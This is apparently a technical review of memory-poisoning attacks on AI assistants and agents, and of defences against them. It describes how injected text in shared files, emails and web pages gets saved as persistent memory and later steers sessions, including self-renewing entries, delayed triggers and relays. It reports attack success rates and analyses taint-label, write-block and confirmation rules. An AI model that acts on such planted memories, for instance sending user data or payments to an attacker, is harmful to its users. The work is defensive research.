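Blocking memory writes after exposure to untrusted content makes sense if memory is clean, because the only danger then is a connector bringing in something bad. Once memory contains an outsider's text, that text can also direct the assistant to a mailbox containing more of the attacker's instructions.

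Forbidding memory and connectors in the same chat, in either order, would have closed this gap. But if ChatGPT loads saved memories into every chat, users would have had to choose between the two features. The system needs to distinguish memories that came from the user from those that came from a stranger's file, which a rule about combining features can't do.

The file got through because the rule identified untrusted sources by product feature. It covered the connected mailbox, which is a connector, but not the shared file, although both contain text that an outsider could have written. A developer who lists sources by who could have written the text would include both.

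OpenAI may have relaxed the separation since, because Memory can now draw on connected apps for some users.

### What planted entries do in later sessions

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a planted memory affects a conversation that doesn't include the original document. The study paired 700 documents, including news articles, legal filings and code, with false memories that an attacker might want the assistant to save, and tested six models.

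Most of the models readily saved the false memories. When the model controlled its own memory tool, GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in 99.8% of cases that concerned the user's preferences or the assistant's behaviour, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 64.2%. For memories meant to influence an agent's actions, Claude's rate fell to 6.5%, while the other five models ranged from 67% to 97%. An automated search had optimised the text of these attacks. A simpler attack from earlier work succeeded in less than 5% of cases on both OpenAI models.

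The researchers then placed 400 false memories among harmless ones and started new sessions. Half of the new requests concerned a subject close to the planted memory. A separate model chose which memories to load. The table shows the range across the six models.

| New session | Entry loaded | Entry affected the outcome, once loaded | Whole attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, related subject | 90–95% | 42–85% | 41–74% |
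| Conversation, unrelated subject | 3–8% | 0–6% | 0–1% |
| Agent task, related subject | 94–98% | 60–89% | 3–66% |
| Agent task, unrelated subject | 13–18% | 6–17% | 0–5% |

The last column includes the chance that the assistant saved the memory, which explains the 3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored memories of that kind, but when the researchers supplied one that fitted the task, it acted on it in 60% of cases. How rarely a model saves such memories is therefore a poor guide to how it treats one already stored.

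The researchers also tried some of their successful attacks by hand on the public websites. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4, and Claude each saved the planted memory in 24 of 25 cases. This isn't a general success rate, because the researchers had picked attacks that already worked. But GPT-5.4 came out after OpenAI's December fix, so ChatGPT could apparently still save memories from outside documents.

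Web agents, which click and type on websites for the user, show a similar effect across sites. In *Poison Once, Exploit Forever*, Zou, Dong and colleagues (2026) built about 280 pairs of tasks in simulated shops, forums and classified listings. The agent's memory held a record of the first task, including a page with injected instructions, and the second task took place on a different site. An attack succeeded if the agent did something on the second site that the user hadn't asked for, such as adding a product to the cart.

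A common protection limits an agent to the website its current task requires. It does little here, because the planted instruction takes effect only when the agent has legitimate access to the other site.

Success rates were lower than in the study by Pulipaka and colleagues. When the websites worked normally, the highest rate was 22.3%, for GPT-5.2, and one of the six models never carried out the attack. The researchers then made the websites unreliable, for instance by dropping clicks and garbling typed text. Attacks designed for such conditions succeeded against GPT-5-mini in 32.5% of cases, compared with 3.6% on a working site, and against GPT-5.2 in 23.4%, compared with 6.4%.

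Zou and colleagues constructed the poisoned records for the test and paired tasks on similar subjects so that the agent would plausibly retrieve them. The rates therefore describe what happens once a poisoned record is in context. The agents were also weak, completing at most 17% of their ordinary tasks, and the rates might be higher or lower for a more competent agent.

### How one entry becomes several

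Neither study measured whether the planted entry led the assistant to write more entries, which is the particular danger of a clean session. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) calls this propagation, meaning that a later session writes a new entry containing the attacker's content or rewrites a harmless entry to include it. The paper distinguishes this from persistence, in which the original entry keeps coming back.

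Their benchmark tests five open-source memory systems on 155 sequences of sessions covering office work, travel, banking and Slack. The attacker's text appears once, in a tool result, and ordinary tasks follow. All five systems were susceptible, though the effects varied a good deal.

The attack is harder to clean up once it spreads to other memory entries. If the assistant acted on the false invoice address in three later sessions, its memory may hold three records of invoices sent there. A user who finds and deletes the original entry leaves these records in place, and they look like ordinary task history.

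The benchmark's software also leaves retrieved memories out of the material the memory system uses to write new entries, which limits direct copying of old entries into new ones. But that material still includes the assistant's own messages and tool calls, which may repeat what an old entry said.

*Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studies memory entries that renew themselves. The retrieved entry sends the agent back to the attacker's web page, and the memory system stores the page again. The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash over 20 later tasks unrelated to the attack and averaged three runs.

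In a memory that keeps recent text and drops the oldest, newer text pushed out ordinary injections, but the self-renewing one was still there at the end. In a searchable store of 3,000 entries, the self-renewing injection accumulated about 240 copies, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. Prompt instructions telling the agent to ignore commands in web content lowered the attack's success rate by only 10 to 15 points, leaving it above 60%.

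The form of the memory mattered more. The attack succeeded about 77% of the time when the agent stored its history word for word, but only about 3% to 15% when it stored reflections or condensed lessons. The researchers rightly don't count condensing as a defence, since some attacks survived it and became standing rules.

A write block was not tested, but it would probably work well against this particular attack. To renew the entry, the agent has to open the attacker's page, which sets the flag, so the block would prevent the second write. The original entry would remain and could still cause harm. An entry that the assistant restates from memory alone is harder to stop, because no web page or email sets the flag.

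### Policy P1 to P4: reading an old entry marks the session again

The remedy is to treat retrieving an untrusted memory as exposure, as stored-entry scope does. In Das and colleagues' proof for their version, a session starts untainted (U), a source is a listed reading tool, and a sink is a tool that sends data out.

- **P1:** A session becomes tainted (T) when the assistant calls a source or retrieves an entry labelled T.
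- **P2:** It then stays T until it ends.
- **P3:** Every new entry permanently takes the session's current label.
- **P4:** While a session is T, the system refuses every call to a sink.

An ordinary write block lacks the retrieval half of P1. Suppose an attacker wrote the supplier's newsletter that arrives by email. The table shows what happens to the invoice address over two sessions.

| Step | If only tool calls taint a session | With P1 in full |
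|---|---|---|
| Monday: the assistant reads the newsletter | Session becomes T | Session becomes T |
| Monday: it saves the address as entry *m* | *m* gets T | *m* gets T |
| Wednesday: a new session starts | Session is U | Session is U |
| Wednesday: the assistant loads *m* | Session stays U | Session becomes T |
| Wednesday: it saves entry *n*, which says that this supplier's invoices go to the new address | *n* gets U | *n* gets T |
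| Wednesday: it tries to email an invoice there | The email goes out | The system refuses |

In the middle column, the label on *m* has no effect, because nothing checks it when the assistant loads *m*. Entry *n* then contains the attacker's address but has a clean label, so even a system that later began to check labels would trust *n*.

### The proof

According to the theorem, no series of incoming emails can make the assistant send data out in a session that has retrieved a tainted memory. The proof is by contradiction, starting from the assumption that the attack succeeds. Here τ₁ is the poisoning session, τ₂ is the later session and *m* is the planted entry.

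1. The attack succeeds, so the system carried out a call to a sink in τ₂. By P4, τ₂ must have been U at that moment.
2. The entry can influence τ₂ only if it is in context, so the assistant must have retrieved *m*.
3. The assistant wrote *m* in τ₁ after reading the attacker's email. P1 had made τ₁ tainted and P2 kept it so. By P3, *m* has the label T.
4. Retrieving *m* made τ₂ tainted by P1, and P2 kept it so. This contradicts step 1.

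The proof doesn't refer to the model's judgement, so a more persuasive email doesn't weaken it. But it depends on the developer's list of sources. In Radware's attack, the injected content arrived in a shared file. If shared files are missing from the list, step 3 fails and *m* is labelled U.

Das and colleagues state that the guarantee doesn't cover an assistant that launders tainted content into an untainted entry, or one that smuggles information through the arguments of permitted tools. P3 already catches ordinary paraphrases, because it labels by session and ignores the wording. It misses writes that the session's label doesn't cover. This would happen if an overnight summariser received transcripts without their labels, or if a user retyped the supplier's address in a new conversation.

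### What P1 costs when memory is always loaded

Because the assistant can keep writing in a tainted session, labels spread from entry to entry, and they never wear off.

How fast this happens depends on how the assistant loads memories. If it loads the whole list every time, a single tainted entry taints every later session. The assistant cannot send an email until the user removes that entry, and all new entries also carry the label.

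Selective loading is gentler. Suppose one entry in twenty is tainted and the assistant loads ten entries chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them is tainted is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

In practice, retrieval depends on the session's topic, so a session about an office move might load several tainted entries while one about recipes might load none. But even a small share of tainted entries would affect many sessions.

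A designer could connect P1 to a write block, so that retrieving a tainted entry also stops new writes. This closes the route directly and keeps labels from spreading. But if a memory list loads in every session, one tainted entry in it would block all saving. It would be better to keep tainted entries out of that list and fetch them only when the user's request needs them.

Checking entries when the assistant writes them can't replace checking them when it reads them. *MemoryDojo* cites a benchmark, MemPoison, in which filters admitted entries that became harmful only when the assistant retrieved them together or when a later event triggered them.

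### RTW-A: refusing the read

Zha and Wang's defence, RTW-A, acts one step earlier than P4. It is meant for agents that store their memory in files, and it starts from a sequence of three events:

tainted write to file *f* → exposed read of *f* → high-risk action.

An exposed read is one in which the file's content reaches the model, or another component that decides what the agent does. If a local program reads the file and returns only a limited result, such as an error code, the read is opaque and RTW-A allows it. High-risk actions include sending messages, running commands, and writing to trusted memory or to files that load automatically. The central rule is

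tainted(*f*) and exposed read of *f* and high-risk actions enabled ⇒ refuse the read.

P1 lets the agent read the tainted entry and then restricts the session. Under RTW-A, the agent either gives up its high-risk actions before reading the entry or works without the entry. Writing to trusted memory is a high-risk action, so an agent that has read the entry can't save new trusted entries. P4 alone would not stop it from doing so.

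Refusing every read of a tainted file would be impractical for some kinds of storage, so Zha and Wang choose a different point of control for each:

- The agent can't change the files that define its identity and policies while it is running. Updates arrive only through a trusted channel, for example with an administrator's signature.
- For notes on a current task, the agent gets write access for a limited time. The notes can't contain future tool calls or changes to permissions.
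- Long-term memory has two stores. Summaries, the model's notes and tool outputs go into a candidate store, which never loads automatically. The system moves a candidate to the trusted store only if it passes checks on its format, source, scope, authority and expiry date. The model can propose an entry but can't approve it.

An agent also has to read web pages and emails that it hasn't stored. After it reads one, the system disables high-risk actions or requires approval for them until someone resets the context or a check outside the model clears the content.

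Zha and Wang prove that the three-event sequence can't be completed, no matter how many agents or files it spans. The system refuses to read tainted content back from a stored file, and if the content arrives directly from outside, the system blocks the action that would follow. The proof assumes that every exposed read and high-risk action passes through the controlling software, that labels persist across sessions and file renames, that the starting state is trustworthy, and that the model can't clear labels itself.

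The proof covers a system that refuses high-risk actions, but the practical rule also lets a person approve them. The guarantee then depends on that person's judgement.

The format check on long-term memory rejects instructions, commands and policy changes, but a false claim can pass it. Dash and colleagues describe a document that presents entering one's password on an outside website as normal network procedure, and the agent stores this as company policy. The invoice address is a similar case. Only the check on the entry's source can reject such entries, so RTW-A also needs accurate origin labels.

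The test evidence is limited. The researchers applied the defence to one agent framework and report that it blocked every attack they had demonstrated while ordinary work continued. They don't give success rates or the number of attempts, and they leave measuring the delay it adds to future work.

### Entries that have no label

All of these rules depend on every entry having been labeled when it was written. In a product that adds labels later, most stored entries have none. The same problem occurs whenever a developer adds a source to the untrusted list. If shared files are added in December, an entry that came from a file in October still has a clean label or none. In its account of OpenAI's fix, Radware doesn't say whether OpenAI removed entries planted before December, and a fix that only blocks new writes leaves them in place.

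Treating old entries as trusted is the easiest choice, but it lets a planted entry affect new sessions for as long as it is stored. Das and colleagues found that planted memories still worked after 100 harmless sessions, so waiting doesn't make old entries safe.

Treating all earlier memories as untrusted is safe, but an assistant that loads its whole list would then start every session tainted from the day of the update. Louck's tests show the same problem on a smaller scale, where a rule that distrusted memories of unclear origin also blocked every legitimate action that relied on them. RTW-A leans towards this approach. It counts a file as clean at the start only if it comes from a trusted, signed baseline, and treats files from users or downloads as external.

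A system that has kept its transcripts can do better by labeling old entries afterwards. It goes through past sessions from oldest to newest and applies P1 to P3 to each. If a listed tool ran before the assistant wrote an entry, the entry gets T. The order matters because an entry from March may depend on one from January, so the system needs the January label first. It also needs a record of which memories each session loaded. Without one, it has to assume that each session loaded every entry that existed at the time, so one tainted entry would taint everything written later.

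Reconstruction has further limits. A memory can remain after the user deletes the conversation it came from, and a transcript can't show that an address the user typed came from a stranger's letter.

The system can ask the user about entries that remain unexplained. It would be easier to ask about an old entry when it is about to matter, for example when the assistant is about to send an invoice to an address of unknown origin. A single review of the whole store is unlikely to work well, because few people will read a hundred lines carefully. Until the user is asked, the entry could inform ordinary answers but not support a sensitive action or a new unlabelled memory. Users will probably recognise a false statement about their own diet or job more easily than a false invoice address.

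## Which proposed rules close which routes

The best direct test of a write block is Trojan Hippo Bench, a simulated email assistant that Das and colleagues built. The assistant reads one malicious email, and the attack succeeds if the assistant sends the user's private details to the attacker 100 harmless sessions later.

The researchers tested each rule against attacks designed to defeat it. For every combination of sensitive subject (finance, health, legal matters, tax or identity), memory type and rule, an automated search wrote variants of the malicious email, tried them on the assistant and refined the better ones for up to 40 rounds. The researchers then tried the best email from each search on four new cases with different wording and personal details. Each figure comes from 60 runs, covering five subjects with four cases each and three repetitions of each case.

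### What the benchmark measured

These are the attack success rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Rule | No memory | Explicit list | Mem0 | Retrieval store | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 5% | 85% | 80% | 85% | 100% |
| Write block for the session | 0% | 0% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Storing only the user's messages | 0% | Does not apply | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Cutting entries to 80 characters | 0% | 85% | 20% | 30% | Does not apply |
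| Labels, and no email from a tainted session | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some attacks worked even on an assistant with no memory, presumably because the malicious email was still in the inbox and the assistant read it again. The 5% attack success rate that remained under the write block is therefore no worse than the rate without memory. On GPT-5-mini, the block cut attack success rates from 15–85% to zero.

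Storing only the user's messages keeps the assistant's replies and all tool output out of memory. With Mem0, for example, the extraction model then receives only what the user wrote. The rule can't protect an explicit list, because injected text can make the model call the memory tool and save whatever the attacker wants. Das and colleagues expected the rule to stop every attack where it applies, and they don't explain the 5% to 10% that remained. Some of those may have come through a second reading of the inbox.

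Cutting entries to 80 characters was the weakest rule. It would not stop a false invoice address, which easily fits within that limit, so the comparison below leaves it out.

The rates in the table are less precise than they would be with 60 independent runs. Every rate is a multiple of 5%, as one would expect if the three repetitions of each case nearly always agreed, so the results may amount to only about 20 independent tests. Zero successes in 20 independent tests would rule out a true rate above roughly 14%, compared with roughly 5% for zero successes in 60.

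When Jiang and colleagues ran the same write block on seven other models, its effect depended on the memory type. With the retrieval store, it reduced attack success from as much as 80% to zero on all seven. With Mem0, it didn't lower the rate on any of them, although the undefended rate was already 15% or less. The few attacks that worked with Mem0 probably didn't need a stored entry, so a write block couldn't stop them, but the published results don't settle this.

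### What the benchmark leaves out

The benchmark's simulated users never relay the attacker's text. Under its threat model, the attacker can't change what the user asks, and the scripted users describe their tax affairs without pasting in a newsletter or typing an address from one. A rule can therefore score zero on this benchmark and still leave both forms of user relay open.

The benchmark also counts only stolen data, so a run in which the assistant stored a false fact but sent nothing to the attacker counts as a success for the defence. Each run used a single memory type, so the results don't cover a product that has both a memory tool and an overnight summariser.

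The researchers didn't test delayed triggers separately, since they didn't compare a turn-long flag with a session-long one. The benchmark by Dash and colleagues offers limited evidence. On agents with default settings, instructions that waited for the user's agreement got into memory in 67.9% of cases on OpenClaw and 76.0% on Hermes. Plain commands succeeded less often on both agents, so an attacker would have reason to wait for a reply even without a turn-long block.

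### Five routes against eight rules

The two tables below list pasted and retyped relays as separate routes because software can observe pasting but not retyping. The first table covers rules that decide whether the system saves something. In that table, "closed" means the attacker's content stays out of memory.

Each cell also gives the kind of evidence behind it. "Measured" means someone tried it on a running system, even if only once. "Proved" means it follows from a theorem with stated assumptions, and "reasoned" means it follows from how the rule works.

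| Route | Write block for one turn | Write block for the session | Storing only the user's messages | Confirmation of the exact text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed trigger | Open: the user's reply clears the flag before the write. Measured. | Closed: the flag is still set when the user replies. Reasoned. | Closed: the reply contains none of the attacker's text. Reasoned. | Closed if the user refuses: the screen shows the entry, whatever the chat has said. Reasoned. |
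| Relay, pasted | Open: no listed tool has run. Reasoned. | Open: a new conversation starts without a flag. Reasoned. | Open: the paste is part of the user's message. Reasoned. | Closed if the user refuses: the screen shows text the user may not have read. Proved. |
| Relay, retyped | Open: the software receives ordinary typing. Reasoned. | Open: the flag doesn't follow the user out of the first conversation. Reasoned. | Open: this is exactly the text the rule saves. Reasoned. | Mostly open: the user already believes the entry. Reasoned. |
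| Paraphrase | Partly closed: a summary written in a later turn gets through. Reasoned. | Closed on every write path that checks the flag: the wording makes no difference. Measured. | Closed: the system doesn't save the assistant's wording. Measured. | Closed if the user refuses: but the note may read like the user's own habit. Reasoned. |
| Earlier memory | Open: loading a memory doesn't set the flag. Reasoned. | Open: the old entry is in context, but the flag is clear. Reasoned. | Closed for new entries: the system doesn't save what the assistant repeats from old ones. Reasoned. | Closed if the user refuses: the new entry appears on the screen before the write. Reasoned. |

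The second table covers rules that let the system save the content but restrict its use afterwards. For the three kinds of label, "closed" means that the entry is marked as coming from an untrusted source, and later checks can use that mark.

| Route | Inherited origin labels | Labels on pasted text | Re-marking on retrieval | Limits on later actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed trigger | Closed: the session stays tainted, so a late entry gets the label too. Proved. | Open: the text came from a tool, not from the user. Reasoned. | Open: the rule acts only when a later session loads the entry. Reasoned. | Less harm: a labelled entry can't lead to an email. Proved. |
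| Relay, pasted | Open: the system counts the paste as the user's words. Reasoned. | Closed: the software records the paste as it happens. Proved. | Open: the entry has no untrusted label to pass on. Reasoned. | Less harm, if the paste has a label. Proved. |
| Relay, retyped | Open: typed text gets the user's own label. Reasoned. | Open: the user pasted nothing. Reasoned. | Open: the entry looks trusted when it loads. Reasoned. | Less harm, but only if the limit also covers typed values. Reasoned. |
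| Paraphrase | Closed: the note takes the least trusted label in the context. Proved. | Open: the label is on the original paste, not on a note about it. Reasoned. | Open: a label lost at the write doesn't come back later. Reasoned. | Less harm, if the note has kept its label. Measured. |
| Earlier memory | Open: a clean session gives its new entries a clean label. Reasoned. | Open: the rule doesn't act on stored entries. Reasoned. | Closed: loading a labelled entry taints the session. Proved. | Less harm: a session that loads the entry can't send email. Proved. |

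Twenty-eight of the forty cells rest on reasoning rather than published tests. Most of these are marked "open", and the reasoning for them is simple. If the user types an address, no tool has run and there is no paste to record. The reasoned cells marked "closed" deserve more caution. The most useful missing experiment would test a session-long flag against delayed triggers, because the argument for the flag is strong but nobody has published a test that isolates its effect.

 

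The eight proved cells come from three designs, each with its own assumptions. The three cells in the pasted relay row come from PerMIT, the one for inherited labels against paraphrase comes from TMA-NM, and the other four come from policy P1 to P4. A product that combined these rules would need its own proof.

None of the proposed rules in the table closes the retyped relay route, which doesn't require a careless user. *ASPI* (2026), a study of how agents' clarifying questions expose them to injection, describes a user who answers the assistant's question after consulting a shared document, calendar entry or email that an attacker has altered. The attacker's text then reaches the assistant as the user's direct answer.

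*ASPI* also describes a weakness in the rule of storing only the user's messages. Some agents ask their questions in a shared Slack or Teams channel, where any member or automated program can reply. If the software treats every reply there as the user's, it stores text the user didn't write.

### Rules that cover each other's gaps

A session-long block on memory writes makes a turn-long block redundant, because the session flag is set whenever the turn flag would be. Most of the other rules close more routes when used in pairs.

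Labeling pasted text as untrusted extends the session-long block and inherited labels to text they would otherwise not cover. If the user pastes the supplier's newsletter into a new conversation on Wednesday, the paste triggers the session-long block. Under inherited labels, a note the assistant then writes about the newsletter is also labeled untrusted.

Label inheritance applies when a memory entry is written, and re-marking applies when it is retrieved. If the entry doesn't inherit a label, a later session finds none on it. Even if it does, anything the assistant writes after reading the entry is unlabeled unless retrieval triggers re-marking.

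Limits on later actions rely on labels to identify untrusted memory entries, and they can contain some of the damage when a label is wrong. Labelling a whole session never misses untrusted content, but one web excerpt makes most of that session's memory inaccessible. Labelling each entry separately keeps memory usable, but the system must work out which sources support which entry, and an attacker can write text that obscures this. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, accepts this risk because a fixed list of permitted actions, enforced outside the model, still limits the actions a mislabelled entry can trigger.

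Confirmation works better with labels because the system has to ask less often. It can save a seat preference typed in a clean session without a dialog box, but it needs one for a note written after the assistant read an email.

### The smallest combination

Two rules close every route except retyped relay, where the user types the injected content themselves. The system stores only the user's messages, and it leaves out anything the user pasted, uploaded or received through a pre-filled link. Because only typed text then gets into memory, this approach can also work for an explicit list of memories, provided that ordinary code checks every save against what the user typed and refuses anything else.

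The price is high. The assistant can't save a travel plan it wrote or a phone number from an email, even when the user asks it to. Adding confirmation as the one exception gives the smallest combination that is still useful:

1. The system saves typed text directly.
2. It treats pasted, uploaded and pre-filled text as an outsider's.
3. It saves anything else only after the user has approved the exact wording on a screen the model doesn't control.

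A delayed trigger, a paraphrase and a restated old memory all produce text the user didn't type, so they lead to the confirmation screen, as does pasted text. The remaining gaps are that the user may retype injected content or confirm it by mistake. PerMIT's trusted store works in nearly the same way.

Without the first rule, the assistant's own notes get in undetected, and without the second, the system treats pasted text as if the user had typed it. Removing the third makes the system much less useful but no less safe.

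This combination defines what the system trusts and treats everything else as suspect, including sources nobody thought of, so it doesn't need a list of untrusted tools. OpenAI's rule missed shared files because it named the sources to distrust.

A small weakness remains because injected text may influence which of the user's words the model saves, even though it can't change them. If the user types "send it to Maria", meaning only this once, the assistant could store the sentence as a standing preference. Saving the whole message with its date would make the mistake easier to spot.

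The three rules apply only to new writes, so a product with an existing memory store has to re-mark or review its old entries as well.

Some systems can't use this combination because they save automatic summaries of long conversations and can't ask the user about each one. They need four rules: inherited labels, labels on pasted text, re-marking on retrieval, and either confirmation or limits on later actions so that the labels have an effect. Untrusted content still gets into memory under these rules, but it stays labelled unless the user retypes it or wrongly approves it.

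### What limits on later actions leave untouched

Limits on later actions reduce the harm from every route because they apply at the end of the attack. Whether the invoice address entered memory by delayed trigger, paste or paraphrase, it does the user no harm until someone sends an invoice or a payment there. If the system pauses before sending and shows the address, the user has another chance to notice that it is wrong.

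For retyped relay the limit can't depend on labels, so it has to cover values the user typed as well.

A planted false fact can cause harm without triggering any action that a rule could check. For example, a claim that one supplier is the most reliable can change a recommendation, and a false medical history can change advice. Louck reports that answers biased by planted memories remained common under every defence tested, including TMA-NM, which by design does not try to prevent them.

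Biased answers are hard to prevent with the same kind of rule. Code can block an email because sending it is a single event, but an answer may draw on many memories at once, and blocking every answer that used an untrusted memory would make memory pointless. The harmful step may also happen outside the system. If a user reads a biased recommendation and phones the supplier, the attacker has succeeded without the assistant taking any action that a rule could block.

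The system can show which memories influenced an answer and where they came from, but this helps only if the user pays attention to it. It can also leave out untrusted entries when the user asks for medical or financial advice, which depends on those entries being labeled correctly.

### What each rule costs

*Utility Under Attack* (2026), a study of memory poisoning, points out that attack success rates don't show how much a system over-blocks or how useful it remains. For example, an assistant that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero.

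Das and colleagues measured usefulness on seven kinds of everyday task. With no defence, Gemini's average score ranged from 74 to 99 out of 100, depending on the type of memory. The rules lowered it by different amounts:

- The session-long write block brought the range down to 54 to 71. The assistant failed completely at two tasks, which were recalling something from a session in which it had read the inbox and answering email with facts from such a session.
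- Storing only the user's messages gave 75 to 89. The main loss was the assistant's own advice. With the retrieval store, Gemini's success at recalling its earlier suggestions fell from 95% to 25%. With Mem0, two other tasks improved by 42 points, because the store contained less clutter.
- Labels combined with a ban on sending email from tainted sessions gave 51 to 71. The assistant could no longer read the inbox and then send a reply, even when the user had dictated the whole reply.

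Which rule reduces the assistant's usefulness least depends on how people use it. Das and colleagues weighted the tasks to match three imagined patterns of use. The write block did best for people who mainly want the assistant to remember things, while storing only the user's messages did best for people who mainly use it for email.

They didn't test a turn-long block, which should disrupt legitimate work less than the session-long one because it refuses fewer writes. Labels add almost no overhead until another rule acts on them. Louck timed TMA-NM's check at 1.3 microseconds per decision, compared with about two seconds for asking a language model to judge a memory. When Louck removed the mechanism that lets outside information become trusted, attacks still failed, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%.

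Re-marking becomes more burdensome as tainted entries accumulate, and labels on pasted text trigger a question whenever the user pastes their own draft. Confirmation takes the user's time and patience, and no one has measured how much for memory writes. PerMIT's gate wrongly rejected between 3% and 14% of harmless requests across seven models when the assistant's own model made the decisions.

Unlike most security work, *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured four defences on ordinary conversations with no attacks in them. One defence blocks any turn that didn't come from the user, which resembles storing only the user's messages. It had no measured downside, but that result is uninformative because the conversations didn't record where each turn came from and the software assumed they all came from the user, so the check could never block anything.

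Bhowmik's results for language-model filters are more useful. A filter that screened each turn before storage blocked 0.4% of turns. Another checked each memory as the assistant retrieved it and dropped 2.2% of them, which left 14.9% of questions missing at least one memory. A reviewer who didn't know the outcomes examined 50 of those drops and found only 2 justified. The second filter checked short extracted entries without the conversations they came from, and it could repeat a mistake each time the assistant retrieved the same entry.

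Neither filter detectably lowered answer accuracy, although the study could have missed a loss of a few points. Most of the dropped memories weren't needed for the answer. A team that watches only accuracy would miss how often a defence withholds information. In one conversation, accuracy changed by 9 points under the check that never blocked anything, so the team might also mistake chance for an effect.

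### Testing each route with harmless markers

A team can test all five routes without writing an attack. A write block is supposed to apply no matter who or what prompted the save, so the tester can ask the assistant for the save directly. The untrusted content needs only a marker, a harmless invented fact that appears nowhere else, such as a project name.

| Route | What the tester does | Result that shows a failure |
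|---|---|---|
| Delayed trigger | Asks for a summary of a file containing the marker, then asks the assistant in the next turn to save it | The marker is in memory with no untrusted label, and no confirmation screen appeared |
| Relay, pasted | Opens a new conversation, pastes a paragraph containing the marker and asks the assistant to save it | The system stores the marker as the user's own words |
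| Relay, retyped | Types an email address that the team owns, asks the assistant to save it, and in a later session asks it to send a blank file there | The email goes out without the system showing the address (the save itself is expected) |
| Paraphrase | Discusses a marked file with the assistant, ends the session and waits until every automatic process has run | Any store contains the marked fact, in any wording, without an untrusted label |
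| Earlier memory | Puts a labelled entry containing the marker in the store, asks about it in a new session and asks the assistant to save its conclusion | The new entry has a clean label |

Every test needs a control, in which the tester types a different marker in a clean conversation and asks the assistant to save it. If that save fails too, memory may be switched off, and the tester can't draw conclusions from the other results.

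Each source should have its own marker. *ZoneClaw* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, describes a test in which three harmless tracking values arrived in separate emails. All three appeared in the agent's memory beside an outsider's planted claim, and again in a message the agent wrote in a later session. Nothing in memory distinguished the claim from the ordinary facts. Because each value was unique, the researchers could follow it at each step.

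The tester should inspect the memory store directly instead of asking the assistant what it remembers. In the same test, the agent named the wrong file as the source of the planted claim. An answer that doesn't mention the marker also doesn't prove the store is empty. Dash and colleagues checked the store first, then asked a related question in a fresh session. Once a planted entry was in memory, it affected the answer in 64.7% of cases on Hermes, which loads its memory automatically, and in 17.4% on OpenClaw, which searches memory only when the model decides to.

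Paraphrase is the hardest route to check, because the marker may not survive word for word. A team can have a second language model compare the entries with the original, as Dash and colleagues did, and check a sample by hand.

The tester has to repeat each test for every tool that returns outside text and every process that writes to memory. The coding fault that Jiang and colleagues found in the benchmark affected the inbox search, so a test that only opened the inbox could have missed it. Uploaded files, phone notifications, forwarded messages and pre-filled links each need their own tests too.

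When ordinary code enforces a rule, even one unlabelled marker is a defect to fix, and a failure rate isn't needed. When the result depends on the model, as with automatic summaries, the tester needs many runs. If no marker gets through in *n* independent runs, the true rate could still be about 3/*n*, which is 15% after 20 runs and 1% after 300.

Testers can use the same session to measure over-blocking. After the assistant reads a harmless file, the tester states a seat preference, asks the assistant to save it, and records whether the preference was saved, silently refused or sent to a confirmation screen. The benchmark by Dash and colleagues includes 2,997 harmless cases for this purpose. A team should rerun both kinds of test whenever it adds a connector or changes how memory works.
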